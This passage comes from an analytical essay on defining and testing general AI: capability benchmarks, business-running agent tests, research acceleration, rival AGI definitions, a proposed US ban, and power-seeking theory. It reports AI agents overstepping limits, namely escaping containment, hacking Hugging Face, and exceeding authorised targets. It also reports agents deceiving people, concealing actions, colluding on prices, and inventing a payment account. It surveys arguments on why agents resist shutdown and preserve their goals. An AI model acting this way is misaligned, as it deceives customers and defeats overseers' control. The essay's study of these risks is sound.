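The exact horizons of the best models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the model could already do nearly everything in the test. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in that suite meant to take eight hours or more. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite has longer tasks, but the times people need for them are again mostly estimates.

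Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human completion times at every step of the calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

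However, each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

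### From tidy tasks to paid work

METR's tasks are mostly about software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas nobody tells the bus driver what would count as a good shop window. The human times are those of a capable newcomer, such as a freelancer on the first day, who is slower than someone familiar with the project.

The November update added some tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Faisal reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations good enough to use, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close, with a rating of "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been clearly below the bar. There are too few such tasks to support a trend.

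Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks the problem is much larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he uses internal data from OpenAI and Google on the work their employees give to AI. At 80% success, the horizon was about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after an adjustment) and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

Those multiples depend on Naam's extrapolation, which converts scores on a general capability index into time horizons. The gap is smaller but still substantial if we instead use the 70 minutes METR measured for Opus 4.6, an older model, on its tidy tasks. Some of the gap may come from how task length is measured, if employees judge it by their own speed and METR uses newcomers' times. Employees also sometimes assign tasks that nobody could complete. Even so, a tester who wants to predict how a system will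 perform in an office should test it on that office's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, did this at the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI on a wider range of work. It uses projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The AI receives the same brief and files as the freelancer did. Human judges compare the two results, and the score is the share of projects on which a reasonable client would find the AI's work at least as good.

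The best agent in October 2025 scored 2.5% on the index. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2 listed scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. This is fast progress, and because the work covers many competencies, training on one kind of problem is a weaker explanation for it than for a rise on a coding benchmark. But Astra fell short on roughly four projects in five. The index also leaves out much of a freelancer's job, such as finding clients and asking them what they meant.

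### Earning money

To test whether a system can gather resources, evaluators have to start it with too little and make it get more. The simplest version gives the system some money and a business to run. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run businesses, put models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each model began with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. It had to find suppliers, order stock by email, set prices and collect the cash.

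Each of these jobs is easy, so the test mainly measures whether a system can keep doing them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with. Breakdowns typically began when a model wrongly assumed that a delivery had arrived, tried to stock the machine, and misread the failure that followed. In one run, Claude concluded that the business had closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. The breakdowns didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a larger memory alone would not have prevented them.

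Results improved considerably within a year. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average in a longer version of the test, which simulates a year.

Real customers are harder to deal with than simulated ones. In *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to below $800. Claude turned down a customer who offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, let customers talk it into discounts, and for a time told them to send payments to an account it had made up.

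Newer models with better tools did better in a second phase, and losing weeks became rare. But when *The Wall Street Journal* tried a version in its newsroom, reporters persuaded the agent to give away its inventory, including a PlayStation, and it ended more than $1,000 in debt. A system that makes money in a simulation may still lose money when people try to take advantage of it.

In April 2026, Andon Labs went further and gave an agent called Luna a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock and hired people to do the physical work, as the bus driver might hire a baker. Of these tests, this one is the closest to the bakery example. New shops usually lose money at first, so the early accounts aren't enough to judge how well Luna runs one.

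In all these tests, someone else provided the starting capital, the legal status and the bank account. The tests show whether an agent can make resources grow, but are weaker evidence of whether it can identify and obtain a missing resource. To check that, a tester could set a goal that requires something the system lacks, such as a paid database or an official permit, and leave several legitimate ways to get it.

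### Being able to gather resources and being inclined to

The definition covers only the ability to acquire resources, so the inclination to acquire them unasked needs a separate test. The bus driver, for example, could probably borrow twice what she needs, but she doesn't.

To test a system's ability to gather resources, the tester tells it to gather as much as it legitimately can and counts what it gets. A poor result may mean the system was reluctant, so the tester should read its reasoning before concluding that it lacks the ability. To test whether the system is inclined to gather resources, the tester sets some other goal, leaves extra money or computing power within reach, and counts how often the system takes any without permission. If it never does, it may be unable to, or it may have recognised the test.

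When OpenAI announced Astra, it reported an experiment on a related inclination: whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when run without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. Lack of skill probably doesn't explain Astra's result, because it scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The result is good news about Astra's inclinations in that setting, but even 100 cases without a violation would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

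Instructions can also change the result. Andon Labs told Opus 4.6 to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. The model promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, and in a version with competing machines it arranged with its rivals to keep prices high. This shows that the model could profit from deception and would do so under this instruction. Measuring how often it would do the same under an ordinary instruction requires another test. Business results like these also can't establish instrumental convergence, which is a claim about agents in general.

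### AI that speeds up AI research

A system that improves AI adds to the means of acquiring competence, like a bus driver who learns to bake and then finds a way to train bakers in half the time.

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining computing power, staffing data, employee surveys and benchmark results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

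EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports faster progress on the AECI, an index of benchmark scores. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4-fold when the data include other companies' models. Because the benchmarks consist largely of tasks with clear answers, they can't show that progress on messier work has sped up as much.

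METR inferred the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the explanation, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. On a simple reading, if Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old pace, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. METR thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

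Outsiders can check only some of this reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The public data points can also be explained in more than one way. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says the released models alone could be read as steady progress with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) fits the same points with a jump followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one, with part of the gain coming from a bigger model rather than from AI doing research.

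Employee surveys can't settle the matter. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report in May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which counts both observed and expected speed-ups. On November 10, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, the company said it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and said it was not relying on observations of current ones. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, read METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed the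 company's early warning threshold, but agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

For the definition, it matters who did which part of the research. METR measured a company in which people and models work together, so the result can't show that a model could improve AI alone. METR still finds models weaker than people at judgments such as choosing a promising research direction. To isolate the model's contribution, a tester could give it a fixed amount of computing power, an existing small model to improve and no human advice, then compare its progress with that of a research team given the same amount of computing power. To test whether the process can be repeated, the tester would also need to have the improved model carry out the next round.

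## Reaching a verdict, and how other definitions judge the same system

A tester who has checked planning, competencies, resources and long tasks has four results and still needs a rule for turning them into a verdict. Reasonable rules can give opposite answers. Suppose two systems get these scores, on a scale where 100 is the level of a competent professional:

| Part | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
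| Evaluating and planning | 95 | 65 |
| Acquiring competencies | 90 | 65 |
| Acquiring resources | 30 | 60 |
| Sustaining long tasks | 85 | 62 |

One rule requires a minimum score on every part. If the minimum is 60, Y passes and X fails, because X scored only 30 for acquiring resources. If the rule is instead a weighted average, with equal weights and a pass mark of 70, X passes with 75 and Y fails with 63. The tester can also publish the four scores as a profile, with no total. This gives no verdict on either system, but readers learn the most useful fact about X, that it could probably run a bakery if somebody else raised the money.

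Bennett's comparison of systems resembles a profile. One system is more adaptable than another if it completes every task the other completes and at least one more. If each can complete a task the other can't, neither is more adaptable.

An average lets high scores offset low ones, even when the strengths can't make up for the weaknesses in practice. For example, a system that plans very well still can't buy an oven without money. The result also depends on the weights. X drops below 70 if acquiring resources counts for more than a third of the total and the other three parts share the rest equally. A geometric mean, the fourth root of the four scores multiplied together, lowers the result more when the scores are uneven. It gives X 68 and Y 63, so both fail.

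*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, uses the best-known average. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. The paper takes ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, from a leading psychological model of human abilities, adapts tests made for people, and gives each domain 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The models did well in domains that depend on knowledge but had severe weaknesses elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. With these weights, a system that was perfect in nine domains but stored no long-term memories would score 90%, although it could not retain what it learned about its job from one day to the next.

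Minimum scores have their own problems. A system that scores 59 fails just like one that scores 5, and every extra part adds another chance to fail by bad luck. If a system is good enough on all four parts but has a 10% chance of failing each test by accident, it passes all four only 66% of the time. The tester should therefore repeat any test with a result close to the minimum.

Requiring a minimum on every part is still the best rule for this definition, because it joins its parts with "and". The rule needs one exception, since competencies and resources can substitute for each other. A system that learns slowly but can hire a specialist should pass on any goal where hiring is allowed. The tester should also publish the profile.

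The minimum score for each part should be the lowest at which the system can finish the chosen goals without a person supplying that part. This is more useful than a human-level minimum, which the definition doesn't require. Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

### The argument for a sharp line

Testers choose where to set a pass mark, but some writers think that general intelligence has a threshold that doesn't depend on that choice. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* supports this view with an analogy to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation that a program can describe. A Turing-complete system can simulate every other Turing-complete system, while one that falls just short can't. The requirements are low enough that quite simple systems meet them.

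Ruthenis's second analogy is to probability theory, whose rules follow from a few reasonable requirements for good reasoning. Anything that reasons correctly from limited information therefore has to obey those rules. If general intelligence resembles these two cases, a system either has it or lacks it, and there may be only one way to have it.

Ruthenis argues that people can model any mathematical object and can group many parts into one new concept, as when they treat a mass of traders as a market. The new concept follows different rules from its parts. Some things are too complicated to hold in memory, but pen and paper help, and Ruthenis counts this as only a quantitative limit. Any agent, in this argument, also needs the ability to model anything, because the world is larger than its mind. It has to rely on summaries, and it can't know in advance what kind of rules the next one will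 follow.

The analogy with Turing-completeness is weaker than it looks because general intelligence is largely the ability to find the right program, and systems can be better or worse at that search. Being able to run any program isn't enough, as with the home computer from 1985. A patient clerk with enough paper could carry out any calculation without ever working out which one would save the bakery. The analogy with probability even supports the opposite conclusion. People constantly break the rules of probability and mostly manage, although Ruthenis writes that any departure from the axioms leads to a very malfunctioning system.

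Ruthenis also accepts that abilities could lag behind the mechanism. Humans lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains reached modern size. In a machine, the new mechanism might be limited, to varying degrees, by little computing power, infrequent use, older habits that override it, or a lack of practice in directing its own reasoning.

An example from the same essay shows how little behaviour reveals about the mechanism. A language model is told that a nonsense word stands for −1 and is asked to add 3 to it. It answers 2, although the word almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. The model may have reasoned about a new symbol, or it may have put the symbol into a ready-made routine for sums. The answer is the same in both cases, so telling which it did would require tools for examining the model's internals.

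### The case for degrees

Part of the disagreement comes from treating generality and skill as one thing. Musser separates them in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general although they could barely put a sentence together. Either quality can therefore increase without the other.

Generality may have several components too. Kriuk (2026), in the independently published book *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, rates large models as excellent at covering many tasks and middling at adapting to a new task without human help, but says they have made almost no progress at changing their own structure to suit a problem. A transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, remains a transformer even when a simple decision tree would work better.

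The last rating matters less than Kriuk suggests, because a model that can run code can write a decision tree and use it, just as a person would. But the other two ratings are enough to make it hard to draw a sharp line, because a system that handles a wide range of tasks but still needs people to adapt it to some of them partly meets the definition.

### The claims about GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, Brockman, the company's president, said that people might look back on this period as when AGI was created. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived".

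The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a pass mark. The society, an organisation of AGI researchers, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed over the decades. Astra's scores vary a lot. It scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 57.2% with tools on the expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam.

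No one has direct results for Astra on some of the older tests. These include Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to hold a conversation as a human would, and the Lovelace Test, in which it has to create something its designers can't explain from its design. For both, the society relies on evidence from earlier GPT models.

The society also warns against crediting Astra with the work of other systems. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and OpenAI used Astra to formalise and verify it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but it doesn't show whether Astra could have found it.

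Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, answered Huang by pointing to a test that he and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. It has ten very different tasks, and they count success on at least eight as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. This is a compromise between requiring success on every task and averaging the scores. A brilliant result on one task can't make up for failure on three others, but a system can fail any two completely and still meet the standard. Since 56 combinations of passes and failures meet it, a tester should report which tasks the system failed.

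### What other definitions conclude

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, gives the most generous verdict. He told Musser that AGI arrived with language models. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig argued that the models of the time were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He reasons that a system must learn a great deal about the world to predict the next word of any text. In people, language is a separate faculty, and some who lose it through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas replies that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models.

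On this view, Astra is plainly AGI, and so were many weaker models before it. The definition used here sets a higher bar. Being able to attempt any request is a sign of goal flexibility, but an agent also has to make progress toward the goal.

The charter of OpenAI, Brockman's company, sets a much higher standard, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Astra's score of about 21% on the Remote Labor Index is far from "most", although freelance projects are only a sample of the economy. The index also counts work that only equals a professional's, while the charter requires outperforming humans. On this evidence, Astra doesn't meet the charter's definition.

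Other economic definitions are easier to test. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) describes two. Nils Nilsson's employment test measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar would ask a system to turn $100,000 into $1 million over several months. Their test is unusual because it checks directly whether a system can acquire resources. One success could be luck, so a tester would need to run the test several times.

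Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) gives grades instead of a yes or no, an idea borrowed from the levels of automation for self-driving cars. It grades the breadth of a system's abilities separately from its performance. The grades depend on what a system can do, not how it does it, so a machine doesn't need consciousness or humanlike thought. They also leave out physical tasks, so Astra's failures with robots wouldn't lower its grade. By contrast, the coffee test suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak requires a machine to go into an average American home and make coffee, which a language model can't attempt without a body.

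GPT-5 was a little over halfway to AGI by the standard of Hendrycks and colleagues. Astra is much stronger, but the best evidence that it can learn comes from single sessions of the ARC-AGI-3 games. Those results therefore provide little evidence about its long-term memory, the domain where earlier models were weakest.

Pei Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with limited resources. His definition sets no threshold, so the judgment on Astra depends on which resource is scarce. Astra usually needed fewer moves than people to learn the ARC-AGI-3 games, but it cost far more per game. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, considers that cost decisive. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason much better. No human meets that standard either, so it works better as a goal for engineers than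 as a minimum requirement for general intelligence.

Bennett accepts Wang's emphasis on adaptation and defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. Such an artificial scientist must choose which questions matter, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance exploring against using what it already knows. In 2025, Bennett wrote that models built mainly by scaling up, such as GPT-4, struggle with novelty "and always will". Astra's success at unfamiliar games doesn't clearly refute this, because Bennett already regarded reasoning models such as o3 as hybrids.

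Astra runs experiments when it explores a game, but the designers chose the game and made sure that it had a solution. Real scientists have to find a problem worth solving, and METR found that models are still worse than people at choosing promising research directions. Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and that it lacks a creative spark. Doing only what a human scientist can do is enough under Bennett's definition, which requires an artificial scientist to equal a human one. Lacking a creative spark would count against Astra, but that is one user's impression.

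Bennett also objects to judging software by itself. Whether an AI succeeds depends on the program, the hardware that runs it and the environment, including the people who decide what counts as success. Changing the hardware or the environment can change the result even if the program stays the same. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also depended on the harness, so any verdict on Astra should specify which harness it used.

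Under the definition used here, the evidence doesn't yet support calling Astra generally intelligent. It plans well in text, learns small, unfamiliar worlds quickly, and can complete some tasks that take a person a working week. However, the vending machine and shop results come from Claude models, so they don't show whether Astra can acquire resources. If the rule requires a minimum score on every part, Astra can't pass while that part has no score. If the scope is paid remote work, the 21% result also counts against Astra, because people would still have to redo most of the projects. An average of the scored parts would look much more impressive, but it would hide the missing score for acquiring resources.

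### Whose values a definition contains

These verdicts differ partly because the definitions reflect different values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI involves value judgements. They call intelligence a thick concept, meaning one that, like health, both describes and evaluates. To test intelligence, somebody has to decide which behaviours count as better than others.

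They find such decisions throughout the debate. OpenAI's standard treats work with little economic value as less important. Leaving out physical tasks ranks mental work above manual work, and may also influence which machines companies build. Intelligence tests for people have long had similar problems. Critics have argued that stereotypes and teachers' expectations affect some groups' scores more than others', and that standardised tests ignore how disabled people perform in everyday social settings. In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring complained that intelligence had come to mean whatever "the tests test".

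One reply is that a definition can serve only to compare systems. People can agree on a set of tests without believing that the tests capture what intelligence is. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call this the deflationary approach and doubt that anyone keeps to it. *Levels of AGI* begins by asking for a common language but goes on to argue that the tasks should reflect what people value beyond money, even if those tasks are harder to measure.

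The objection holds for scope, weights and pass marks, which somebody has to choose. It applies less to the ability the definition describes. That ability includes skill at pursuing goals that almost everyone condemns, such as ruining a rival's bakery, so a tester can recognise it without approving of how an agent uses it. Once the tester has fixed the scope, the results don't depend on anyone's values either. For example, people can disagree about whether freelance work matters, but that doesn't change how many projects Astra completed well.

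Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that definitions contain values, but they want the people who write definitions to state those values openly, and they want more people to help choose them. They warn that otherwise the most powerful companies will decide. The claims about Astra illustrate this problem, because Brockman and Huang both lead companies that sell AI or the chips for it, and neither stated a standard that others could dispute.

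### A definition with legal force

A bill in the United States, which has not become law, would impose prison sentences based on a definition of this kind. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on the day OpenAI released Astra, and introduced it later in September 2026.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill defines superintelligence as either a system that outperforms people in most cognitive domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used the words "match or exceed" for the first kind. A system that equalled competent professionals at everything and surpassed them at nothing would therefore fall under the earlier wording but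 not the later one, although most definitions would call it AGI.

The bill also bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as a characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and a single one is enough. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion article, quotes the first, which is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) names three more:

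- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

A rule that requires only one trait covers more systems, including narrow ones, than a rule that requires every part. A program that could only hack would qualify, and a poker program that bluffs might too, depending on how a court read "deceive". This breadth can be reasonable in a law about danger, where missing a dangerous system may be worse than banning a harmless one. But a court's finding that a system had a precursor trait would not establish that it was superintelligent, or even generally intelligent.

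Reason argues that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. When the sponsors announced the bill, they said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Good evidence supports the claim about hacking. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes an incident that Sanders cited, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment. The agents also tried to hide their actions, which is relevant to the trait of deception.

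The research trait is less clear. Reason grants that people could debate whether the speed-up METR estimated at Anthropic counts as "greatly" accelerating research, and considers "automate" the simpler case. But people still did part of that research, so a court would first have to decide whether automating the rest is enough.

The article also objects that the bill bases punishment on what a system could do rather than on harm it has done. The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, an offence that doesn't require detonation. This comparison answers the general objection but doesn't make the traits clearer. The bill covers reckless violations as well as intentional ones, so a developer would need to know in advance which tests a system must not pass, and the phrase "could lead to superintelligence" doesn't specify any.

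The bill's temporary pause on advanced AI uses a much simpler standard. According to Stan, it would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had set rules. A developer can count operations without judging intelligence. But the count measures training computation rather than capability, so a company with a more efficient training method could build a more capable system and stay below the limit.

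## Working out which safety problems follow from the definition

The bus driver meets the definition and harms nobody, so general intelligence isn't dangerous in itself. Still, each part of the definition raises a safety problem. Each problem follows partly from what the definition means and depends partly on evidence about real systems.

### Any goal includes bad ones

By definition, general intelligence works for any goal, including harmful ones. Having it therefore does not give a system good goals.

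The orthogonality thesis is nearly the same claim about intelligence and final goals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, illustrates it with machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on an island or to calculate digits of pi. He thinks such goals would be easier to build into a machine than humanlike values. He allows some exceptions, since a very simple mind might have no room for a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

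A common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent machine would work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom answers that he means only instrumental intelligence. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Even if moral truths exist and would motivate anyone who fully understood them, a machine could plan brilliantly and lack whatever it takes to understand them. (Some critics suspect that the wider risk argument relies on a second, richer meaning of "intelligence".)

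The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. Only evidence about training can show which goals real systems end up with. A bad goal can also come from a user, such as a criminal who asks a flexible system for help with a crime.

### Planning creates goals that nobody specified

The steps in a plan are instrumental goals, pursued because they help achieve something else, so a system that plans has instrumental goals by definition. If a developer specifies only the final goal, the system chooses the instrumental goals itself.

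In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that a system can be dangerous even if its final goal is harmless. He expects almost all advanced systems to protect themselves, acquire resources and stop others from modifying their utility functions (their internal measures of success). He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless designers counteract them.

Bostrom's list of convergent goals is similar:

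- staying in operation;
- keeping the same final goals;
- improving one's own reasoning and knowledge;
- developing better technology;
- acquiring resources.

Each would help with many different final goals. An agent won't open a bakery if someone has switched it off or retrained it to want a laundry instead. But Bostrom adds qualifications that summaries often omit. Acquiring knowledge takes time and resources, and an agent with reliable advisers may not need much of its own. Intelligence can also stop being useful. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its brain. An agent might also change its own final goals, for example to convince a business partner that it will keep a promise.

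Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the claim that rational agents will tend to preserve their goals. They argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because it pursues the goal until the change and no longer has it afterwards. This shows that changing one's goals needn't be irrational, but it is less convincing about an agent that learns today that an update planned for tomorrow will change its goal. If that goal is to open a bakery, the agent still has it today, and blocking the update is a means to it.

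### A small example of convergence

Suppose an AI agent is choosing premises for a bakery. It can sign for shop A today. If it waits until tomorrow, it loses A but can sign for B, C or D. We don't know what the agent wants in a shop, so we treat the values it places on the four shops as independent draws from one continuous distribution.

The agent should wait unless A is the best of the four. Each shop is equally likely to be the best, so

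P(waiting is best) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

If waiting kept n shops available, the probability would be n/(n + 1), or about 91% for ten shops. The agent waits because the shop it wants is probably among the three, so it doesn't have to like having options.

The result depends on four conditions:

- The agent chooses the shop. If the landlord picks B, C or D by lottery, the agent has to compare A with the average of the others. For a symmetric distribution, the probability falls to 1/2.
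- The shops differ. If B, C and D are identical units in one arcade, waiting offers only one real alternative, and the probability is again 1/2.
- Waiting is cheap. Suppose values are uniform between 0 and 1 and waiting costs c. The probability becomes 3/4 − c + c⁴/4, which is about 50% when c is 0.25.
- Nothing favours A in advance. If developers trained the agent to want shops like A, the four are no longer equally likely to be the best.

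### From four shops to a theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a more general version. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, each of which gives a reward. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. They define the power of a state s as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

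POWER(s, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the maximum discounted reward the agent can collect starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because the agent can't control where it already is. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose the rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A shutdown state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the expected value of one draw. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two draws.

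The theorems don't need independent draws. Instead, they take any set of rewards and consider every way of rearranging them among the states. In the bakery example, four different values can be arranged in 24 ways, and the best shop is B, C or D in 18 of them, which again gives 3/4. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates the two main results in roughly this form:

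- If the futures available from one state include a relabelled copy of those available from another, at least as many arrangements give the state with more futures the greater power as give it the lesser.
- If two actions lead to separate regions, and the larger region contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one, entering the larger region tends to be optimal under at least as many arrangements as entering the smaller.

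Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit. Nearly any other region of the model contains a copy of that state, so most ways of assigning rewards to states favour staying on. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the result from optimal agents to a wide range of other decision-making procedures.

Turner and colleagues don't say when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible, and they leave extending their results from optimal policies to trained systems for future work. They conjecture, but don't prove, that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others.

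### What random desires would lead to

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants that a superintelligent agent's desires might be random and then calculates what such an agent would do. In a single choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. Over longer sequences of choices, he finds that it tends to leave less to chance, to keep its desires as they are, and, as in the bakery example, to choose acts that allow more choices later.

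None of the three is the same as seeking power, or even seeking survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe exit or play Russian roulette, and gets the same offer each time it survives. Playing leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play than to leave.

He also separates having something from pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him, but he won't try to become one because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail. Delay matters in the bakery example too, where an agent whose only goal is to deliver milk quickly would do worse if it stopped to gather resources first. An outcome can also be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they probably won't say either.

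*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the original claim. It measures an agent's power by the set of lotteries the agent can bring about, where a lottery gives each final outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this description, provided that a surviving agent could do nothing and let happen whatever would have happened without it.

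Gallow and Tarsney reach different conclusions about survival partly because they describe outcomes differently. Gallow's agent may care about how a result comes about, so it could prefer being switched off to sitting idle, while Tarsney's agent cares only about the final result. Tarsney's model suits a system whose only goal is to have as many bakeries as possible, and Gallow's suits one with scruples about its methods. Developers try to train AI systems to have such scruples, so which model applies depends partly on how well they succeed.

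Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and two positions. The first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that values only one outcome expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second, so we can't say which position is more powerful without knowing something about the agent's goals.

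### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad accepts that power would help with many goals. But an argument for catastrophe must show that many agents would pursue power, and would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help him too, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law.

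He raises three objections to using Turner's theorems to fill this gap. One is that the theorems mostly concern shutdown. They may show that an agent determined to disempower people would resist being switched off, but not that an agent would have that goal.

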